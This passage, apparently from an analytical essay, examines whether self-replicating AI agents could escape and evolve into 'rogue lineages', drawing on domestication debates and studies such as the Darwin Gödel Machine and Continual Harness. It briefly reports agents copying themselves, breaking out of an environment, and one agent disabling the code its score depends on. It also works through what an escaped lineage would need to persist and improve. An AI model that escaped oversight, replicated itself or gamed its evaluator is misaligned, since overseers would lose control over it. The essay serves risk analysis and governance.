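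Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders selected dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is a fair answer to the claim that opaque systems can't be domesticated. It is less reassuring about rare failures, because one bad dog can do only limited damage, while a company may run thousands of copies of the same faulty agent. A single escaped agent could also start a rogue lineage, though many such lineages would die out by chance.

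Müller and colleagues also think that AI systems could gain leverage over people through deception, and might use that leverage to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate people who do. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread if the trick works. By contrast, whether a language model is copied in the future doesn't depend on whether it fools a particular user.

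This is a good objection to treating every false statement by a chatbot as a survival strategy, but it applies less well to systems that evolve agents. If a scaffold gets a high score by fooling its evaluator, and the score determines how many descendants it leaves, then the deception helps its lineage survive.

### Many selectors without a plan

Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and the people who do so want different things. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the April paper says this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that domestication was usually decentralised, and that thousands of breeders produced medieval crops and dog breeds through individual decisions, many of them unconscious. He thinks varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish, just as dogs have evolved in many directions.

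Variety in users' preferences protects against this if the preferences cancel out, but not if users share a preference. Suppose half of all users prefer polite agents and the other half prefer blunt ones. Both types leave the same number of copies on average. But suppose everyone also slightly prefers agents that ask for permission less often. If those agents grow by a factor of 1.1 per generation and the others by 0.9, their share rises from 50% to 88% in ten generations, even though nobody set out to breed agents that act without supervision.

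Boudry and Friederich explain that Charles Darwin described "unconscious selection" as a step between deliberate breeding and natural selection. In unconscious selection, people change a breed by favouring certain individuals without planning the outcome. The users in the example do this, since each controls only a few copies and nobody controls the whole breed.

People who select agents without coordinating would still be breeders in the sense that matters most for a rogue lineage, because their agents would disappear if everyone stopped running them, while a lineage that had obtained its own servers could continue. Uncoordinated selection could produce traits that make an escape more likely, such as a habit of acting without permission, but the escape would still be a separate event. Similarly, many biologists regard house cats as only partly domesticated, even though they live with people,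 because most of them choose their own mates.

### Ability and control

The April paper argues that domesticated animals stayed under control because people bred them for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which had no effect on human control. According to the paper, people will instead select AI systems for cognitive ability, and so reduce the advantage that lets humans control them. Boudry points out that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. In his view, a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

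Chess computers are an easy case because skill at chess doesn't help a program get past a password. Programming ability can help, and in the replication tests, more capable models were generally better at copying themselves. Selecting for general ability can therefore make an agent better at escaping, even if nobody wants that.

Boudry's point is about motives, though, and a stronger agent isn't necessarily more inclined to escape. Researchers told the agents in those tests to replicate. But the Hugging Face incident shows that an agent can break out of its environment without a drive for independence, as long as a break-in is useful for its task and within its abilities.

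The comparison with animals is also weak because dog breeders did select for traits that affected control, such as obedience and low aggression. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research acknowledges that breeding made domesticated species more controllable. People can therefore select for ability and control together. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that AI companies are doing so, because newer models score better on alignment tests. How reassuring those scores are depends on the tests, since an agent may behave differently when nobody is testing it. Breeders have less difficulty because they can usually tell whether a dog bites.

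### Bred-in traits after escape

A reader of Boudry's essay comments that feral dogs keep domesticated traits such as curled tails and short jaws, and are more likely to lick people than bite them. The reader expects escaped AI agents to keep much of their docility too, since there has never been a wild AI. The comment gives no data on dogs, but the reasoning is sound for the first few generations. After that, how long a trait lasts depends on how much it hinders survival and reproduction, and on whether any agents lack it.

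Suppose 99% of the agents in a new rogue lineage are docile, meaning they refuse to steal computing power, and every agent copies itself faithfully. The table shows how long the docile share would take to fall to half if docile agents left fewer successors than the others. The last column uses the pace of Palisade's four-server chain, about 54 minutes per copy, a pace that is probably much too fast for machines that nobody has prepared.

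| Fewer successors for docile agents | Generations | At one generation a day | At the pace of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 15 months | 17 days |
| 10% | 44 | 6 weeks | 39 hours |
| 50% | 7 | 1 week | 6 hours |

A trait that greatly reduces an agent's fitness could therefore disappear within weeks, while one that reduces it only slightly might last for more than a year. Docility might also help an agent, for example if honest work attracted paying customers and theft attracted security teams, and selection would then preserve it.

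Traits can also fade without selection. If edits removed docility from 2% of copies in each generation and nothing restored it, about half of the population would have lost it after 35 generations.

AI agents differ from dogs in where they store such traits. An agent's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes largely from its base model. If every agent copied the same weights exactly, selection would have no variation in them to act on, and this part of the agents' docility could last indefinitely. But unlike a line of dogs, a lineage of agents could also lose it in a single step by installing a different model, as the Claude agents did with Qwen in the Palisade tests. Changes to the prompt can also weaken it.

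The first members of a rogue lineage would also be an unusual sample. People abandon dogs of every temperament, but an agent that escapes without help has already done something a fully docile agent would not do. Someone who releases agents on purpose can choose ones without safeguards. The docile share might therefore be far below 99% at the start. Docility would be most likely to persist if ordinary agents were accidentally left running because everyone had forgotten about them, although such agents might not try to copy themselves at all.

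### How near the danger is

Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection among freely reproducing AI systems could produce agents that resist being switched off. Stuff reports that the April paper's authors recognise that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and thinks such a release will probably happen one day, by accident or through malice.

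Boudry and Müller and colleagues disagree about how bad feral AI would be. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but those animals had no allies, whereas people would have tame AI systems working for them against feral AI. Müller and colleagues think the risk of society collapsing justifies planning for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

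On timing, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, for example when opposition to nuclear power prolonged air pollution from fossil fuels. This dispute matters for regulation, but neither argument is evidence about how soon a rogue lineage could appear. The "converging 'intuition'" of experts that Müller and colleagues mention isn't evidence either, unless those experts have predicted well on similar questions.

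The replication results that Müller and colleagues cite are better evidence. They make the danger look closer than it did when Hendrycks wrote in 2023, because a lineage can't begin until agents can copy themselves. But they give little evidence about whether the copies could support themselves, and agents' poor earnings in open markets suggest that this is still difficult. Rana and Singh make the related criticism that the line between breeder and ecosystem settings will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds.

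Boudry's argument from history concerns a later stage. The April paper asks whether AI is approaching a "Wuhan moment", and he replies that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had undergone selection in the wild for a very long time, while AI has only ever been domesticated. *Instrumental succession* similarly contrasts human goals, which evolved in the service of reproduction, with AI's engineered history. Müller and colleagues say that Boudry misread the Wuhan comparison, which was about acting on known risks before a disaster.

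His point about history still matters, but less for language-model agents than for a virus. A virus had to evolve every ability it uses to spread. An escaped agent would already be able to write code, and might know from its training data how people avoid detection. The April paper adds that a language model could work out which functions it lacked and find code for them, as Stuff reports. Selection would then mainly have to change how agents used these abilities.

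## Which parts of the loop a rogue lineage would have to supply

Selection can change how escaped agents use their abilities only if the other parts of the evolutionary loop also work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the scoring harness handles most of those parts. A rogue lineage's surroundings would supply some of them, because machines fail, providers close accounts and money runs out whether or not anyone wants the agents to evolve, but the lineage would have to supply the rest itself.

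| Part | What a scoring harness provides | What the world provides unasked | What the lineage must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Starts every new agent | Nothing | All of it |
| Inheritance | Gives the child its parent's code | Nothing | A complete copy, including whatever makes agents copy themselves |
| Source of variation | Asks for a change, which the agent writes | Accidental faults | Useful edits |
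| Test of viability | A trial that can't harm the parent | Broken agents stop running | A trial before an edit takes effect |
| Selection signal | A score within hours | Removal and scarcity | Nothing, unless it needs a faster signal |
| Archive | Every working agent | Published models and software | Copies of its own earlier versions |
| Computing power | A budget | Prices and limits | Income or some other means of access |
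| Base model | Access to a model | Open-weight models to download | A running copy, or access to one |

If a rogue lineage relies on the outside world to remove agents that no longer work, it may lose any money or data that only a particular agent could reach when that agent breaks itself on a rented server.

Published models and software are an unintended partial archive for a rogue lineage. Agents that lost their files could download the published versions again, but not any changes the lineage had made.

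A lineage can persist with only copying, inheritance, computing power and a base model. The other parts of the loop affect whether it also improves. The lineage does not have to supply one of these parts, the selection signal, but that signal may be very slow.

### Rana and Singh's checklist

Rana and Singh drew up their five properties for regulators, so the properties offer an independent check on this division. They argue that such an assessment is urgent partly because of the system in *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent that rewrites its own prompt, tools and memory as it plays a video game. "Harness" here means the agent's scaffold, not a program that scores it.

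| Property | DGM | Continual Harness | Palisade's four-server chain | Spore.fun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | By the scoring harness | None | By the agents | Automated, with developers' help |
| Heritable persistence | Prompts and code | A later run can start from a saved scaffold | Model, scaffold and prompt | Settings |
| Variation | Agents edit their code | The agent edits its scaffold | None on purpose | Random changes and people's proposals |
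| Selection pressure | Benchmark score | None between agents | None measured | Token price |
| Access to an environment | A sandbox | A game | Four prepared servers | Social media and a blockchain |

Continual Harness cannot replicate itself, so it can't become a lineage unless something else copies it. Spore.fun comes closest to having all five properties on the checklist, yet its first agent's descendants did not last. The checklist can identify a system that might evolve, but it doesn't measure whether the system could support itself. It also counts benchmarks and survival as the same property, "selection pressures", although they may favour different agents.

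Rana and Singh also propose limits on release, such as barring agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. These limits cover computing power and copying, which people still supply in the DGM. A rule against self-modification would instead restrict the part of the loop that the DGM's agents already perform.

### The cost of losing the score

An invented example shows how slow selection can be when nobody keeps score. Two variants of an agent copy themselves equally often, but one has a 0.90 chance of surviving each week and the other has a 0.95 chance. The better variant starts as 1% of the population, or one agent for every 99 of the other kind. This ratio grows by a factor of 0.95 / 0.90 each week, and has to reach 99 to 1 for the better variant to make up 99% of the population:

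(0.95 / 0.90)^t = 99 × 99 = 9,801

t = ln 9,801 / ln 1.0556 ≈ 9.19 / 0.0541 ≈ 170 weeks

This is more than three years, and the calculation assumes constant conditions throughout. If agents edited themselves once a day, each lineage would accumulate nearly 1,200 further changes in that time. Harris's proof shows that the faster-growing trait eventually takes over, but not how long that takes.

A lineage could speed this up by counting survivors and switching every agent to the better variant. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of copies of each variant that it would have to watch for a week:

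n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Running 860 copies for a week would cost about $145,000–290,000 at the $1–2 an hour that Air and colleagues estimate for a small model. The copies could do their usual work during the test, so this need not all be an extra expense. A smaller lineage could watch 43 copies of each variant for ten weeks if it replaced any it lost.

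The lineage would also need some way to collect the results, since an agent that has disappeared can't report its own loss. If it tested 20 edits that made no difference, on average one would look better or worse by chance at the 5% significance level.

The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks. A harness would need to test each agent on about 1,560 tasks to tell one that solves 50% from one that solves 55%, many more than the 60 to 200 that the DGM used on SWE-bench. But about 36 tasks each are enough to tell 20% from 50%, and a harness can repeat a test without losing the agents. A lineage without a score mainly loses speed and the ability to repeat tests easily.

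#### Random drift

Natural selection can work without anyone detecting the difference between variants, but the difference has to outweigh chance. Suppose a lineage has ten agents of each of two variants, and each week it loses an average of one agent of the worse variant and 0.5 of the better one. The better variant would lose fewer agents in only about 48% of weeks, the same number in 35%, and more in 18%. With a thousand of each at the same loss rates, the better variant would almost never lose more.

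Biologists call such chance changes in a population "random drift". Even if two variants are equally good at surviving, one will eventually replace the other in a population of limited size. Each of ten equally fit agents has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming the ancestor of the entire population.

Drift can also remove improvements. If a copy of a randomly chosen agent replaced each agent lost from a large population, a single agent of the better variant would be copied at a rate of about 10% a week and removed at a rate of about 5%, so its line would have about a 50% chance of dying out. If the better variant's weekly survival were 0.91 instead of 0.95, that chance would be about 90%.

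The better variant's advantage is so small that the worse one would take over about 37% of the time in a population of ten that began with five of each. A rogue lineage would probably start small, so its early history might depend mostly on luck.

### Agents that inherit an evaluator

A lineage could avoid some of this waiting if each agent carried its own test of how well it was doing. David Ackley and Michael Littman tried a version of this in a 1991 simulation, described in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Agents in a grid world look for plants to eat, avoid carnivores and shelter in trees. Birth and death rates depend on what the agents do and are not set by the program.

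Each agent inherits two small neural networks. An action network chooses its moves, and an evaluation network turns what the agent senses into a single number for how good its situation is. Only the action network changes during the agent's life. Learning makes the agent's last action more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rises from one step to the next, and less likely if it falls.

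The agent has an internal score that guides its learning but does not directly affect how many offspring it has. If its evaluation network rewarded walking into walls, the agent could learn to do that very well and die early as a result. Useful evaluation networks spread because agents that learn from them live longer and have more offspring.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation because the original paper omitted important settings and reported no statistical tests. They also tested a version that replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules. They ran 4,000 trials of each version, with a limit of 2,000 steps per trial. The table shows the average number of steps before a population died out or reached the limit.

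| Version | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither, with fixed random networks | 905 | – |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps. Learning made much more difference than evolution. Neural networks that evolved without learning did worse than the random agents, possibly because 2,000 steps are too few for selection to make up for harmful mutations. Combining learning with evolution worked best for both designs, though for neural networks it was only 6% better than learning alone.

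An internal test can work faster than selection by survival alone because it gives many more results. An agent with a 0.90 chance of surviving each week lasts about ten weeks on average, and its death gives selection only one result, whereas an evaluation network gives one at every step. For a language-model agent, the equivalent might be a set of checks in its scaffold, such as whether it finished its last job and how much the job cost. Its copies could inherit these checks with the rest of its code.

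#### What an evaluator should reward

It may seem obvious that an evaluator should reward whatever counts as fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, show that this isn't always best for an agent that has to learn. They define the optimal reward function as

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent's life when it learns from reward function r, F(h) is its fitness in that life, and E averages over the environments it might face. The agent tries to maximise r, but the search for a good r compares reward functions by F.

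In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step in which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat when it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions based on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

| State | Reward in the best function |
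|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The best function penalises thirst by 0.04 while the agent is hungry, which encourages it to drink before it tries to eat. Every function that did better than rewarding fitness alone included some penalty for thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered a lot. Some functions made water so attractive that agents were thirsty much less often but achieved lower fitness.

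An agent in a rogue lineage would need money to stay online and make copies, but a lineage that selected agents by their bank balance could choose the wrong ones. Suppose one agent ends the month with $500 and no copies, while another ends with $50 and two working copies. A test that rewards the balance would favour the first agent and could lead the lineage to adopt its code. Like a benchmark score, the balance can differ from how well an agent survives and copies itself.

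#### How bad tests can last

Selection can correct an inherited test, but only if the test's faults reduce the lineage's survival or reproduction enough. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated agents whose chances of dying and reproducing depended on their energy rather than on anyone ranking them. Each agent inherited, with small mutations, a reward for eating and a reward or penalty for moving, and learned from them during its life.

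Selection by survival produced positive rewards for eating from random starting values, as expected. The values for movement split into two groups, a slight penalty in some agents and a large reward in others. The large reward is surprising because it can make agents waste energy by moving too much.

Evolution stopped when food was too plentiful. A lineage with plenty of computing power might similarly keep a poor test for a long time, because even its wasteful agents would survive.

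Inherited behaviour can also hide a bad evaluator. Ackley and Littman followed one long-lived population and attribute its success partly to the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps agents survive and selection then favours those that need to learn less. They attribute the population's eventual extinction partly to "shielding". A fault can build up in an evaluator when something protects agents from its consequences. If agents avoid predators by instinct, an evaluator that mistakenly favours predators may do little harm until the instinct weakens.

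An accurate evaluator may also become outdated. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) argues that an animal's inborn system for judging its actions has to evolve along with those actions. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) adds that animals can't replay their past choices to find better ones, and that the behaviour needed for survival can change as other individuals evolve. For example, a test that penalised spending would become harmful if cheap providers started removing the lineage's agents and more expensive ones did not.

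Agents that can edit their scaffolds might also edit the test. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, the evaluation network is fixed for life, so an agent can't learn to raise its own score by changing the network. A rogue lineage would need similar protection, or an agent could disable the code its score depends on, as the DGM's Agent 114 did. People can keep a bad benchmark running for as long as they pay for it, whereas a lineage with a sufficiently bad test would eventually die out, although the 170-week example shows that this may take a long time.

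### Improvement without a reset

The agents in Continual Harness keep changing while they play Pokémon Red or Pokémon Emerald, whereas most agent-evolution systems restart after each test. Each agent starts with an image of the screen, a simple text map, the game's buttons and a generic prompt. At regular intervals, the same model that plays the game reads a record of recent play and looks for problems such as walking in circles or failing tools. It then edits the prompt, skills, memories and specialised helper agents, and the game continues from the same point.

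These edits don't require a score. Karten and colleagues counted the milestones that agents reached, but the agents did not have the list. The results in Emerald depended strongly on the base model. The costs below are for model calls.

| Model | Without self-editing | With self-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 in the best version |
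| Gemini Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% at similar or higher cost |

The Pro figures are for an agent that started from scratch, while the best Flash version started with a scaffold from an earlier run. The weakest model did worse whenever it edited itself. A lineage that ran on small models to save money might therefore lose the ability to make useful edits, in which case it would do better to copy itself unchanged.

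Some skills improved a lot in agents with the Pro model. At first, their routes around obstacles were nearly 50% worse than the best possible route, but the gap soon fell below 10%. In a later post, also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten reports that saved skills produced 62% of the agent's actions across 25 games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. An agent that reuses its skills doesn't have to solve the same problem again, which would be especially useful if it paid for every call to a model. Karten thinks the next step is to check the evidence behind each edit more strictly.

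In Pokémon Red, agents that started with a scaffold from an earlier run and kept editing it reached every milestone more efficiently than those that started from scratch. The improvements were therefore heritable in principle, although the researchers copied the scaffold into the new runs.

This is good evidence that an agent can improve without a benchmark or a reset. But a game lets an agent try again after it fails. In an earlier project by the same team, Gemini needed 18 to 20 attempts at each of the four opponents before the final champion in Pokémon Yellow Legacy, and beat the champion on its fourth attempt. An agent that lost its only server would not get a second attempt. The tools a Continual Harness agent uses to edit itself are also fixed, so a bad edit can't stop it from editing itself again.

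#### When an edit fails

The earlier project shows what can happen when an agent replaces a working part. On 29 August 2025, the agent wanted to fly to a power plant in the game but kept selecting the wrong menu item. It deleted its menu tool, wrote a new one, and added a note to its memory to trust the new tool's output. But its requests to the tool were in the wrong format, and it got stuck for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours.

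The memory note made the fault harder to correct because it was an instruction to trust the new tool. If a rogue agent passed such a note to its copies, they might all inherit the same problem. With a safe place to test edits, the agent could try the new tool before deleting the old one. A rogue lineage might simply use a spare copy on another machine, but it would have to pay for the spare.

A rogue lineage would need to test each edit on old tasks as well as the current problem. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a change to the scaffold can help with recent tasks and break older abilities, even if the base model stays the same. Its remedy is to evaluate each proposed change and commit it only if the agent can still do what it could before. To do this, a lineage would need to keep examples of old tasks, including rare ones. An agent that tested only its daily work might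 not discover that it could no longer restore a backup until it needed to.

A record of its ancestors would help a lineage deal with faults that appear later. The system in *Prime Agent* (2026) stores each version of an agent's scaffold with the reason for the edit and its intended effect, and can go back to an earlier version. In the DGM's experiments, removing the archive and selection by score together eliminated most of the improvement. Rana and Singh want developers to keep similar records of prompts, memories, tools and model changes. A lineage's own record would be little use if every copy stored it with the same provider and the provider closed the account.

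Some repair is possible without such tests. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that looks at how a task went and then revises the stored advice the agent used on it. The system doesn't replay old tasks or use separate test data, yet it outperformed other memory methods on three benchmarks and could correct outdated advice. But it can learn from a failure only if the agent is still running afterwards.

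### A base model that is hard to retrain

A lineage could copy an open-weight model without being able to improve it. Zhang and colleagues left retraining out of the DGM because retraining takes a lot of computing power and would make the system much more complex. Karten and colleagues did train open-weight Gemma 4 models during play, but with help from a stronger model.

The Gemma models first learned from records of stronger models' games. Then, after every 256 steps of play, another model scored the agent's moves, and Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied better moves for the low-scoring stretches. The model trained on these corrections made steady progress in Pokémon Red, while the untrained model made none. According to Karten and colleagues, even the largest Gemma model they tested, with 31 billion parameters, was not capable enough to be its own teacher.

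If a lineage relied on a company's model as a teacher, the company could stop the lineage's training. The lineage could more easily improve by switching to a better open-weight model whenever someone published one. People would then unintentionally supply this part of its evolution. But the old scaffold might not suit the new model. The DGM's Polyglot scaffold, for example, barely helped Claude models.

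### Lasting without evolving

A rogue lineage that copied itself unchanged wouldn't need an archive of different versions, an evaluator or a safe place for edits. It would still need spare copies, and enough income or other access to computing power to replace the agents it lost.

Whether evolving is worth the resources it takes depends on how quickly conditions change. Suppose two lineages each start with 100 agents. One copies itself unchanged and grows by 10% in the first month, but its growth rate falls by one percentage point each month as security teams learn to recognise it. The other uses part of its resources to test edits, which lets it keep up with the security teams and grow by a steady 3% a month.

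| After | Unchanged lineage | Lineage that edits itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 170 agents | 134 agents |
| 15 months | 154 agents | 156 agents |
| 21 months | 96 agents | 186 agents |

The unchanged lineage is ahead for more than a year. If conditions stayed as they were in the first month, it would have about 740 agents after 21 months, four times as many as the other lineage. Conficker persisted on neglected computers, where conditions were closer to this stable case.

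Exact copies can also keep up with some changes without evolving, as the Toronto worm's agents did by reading new security notices. So a lineage's survival, even for years, would not by itself be evidence of evolution.
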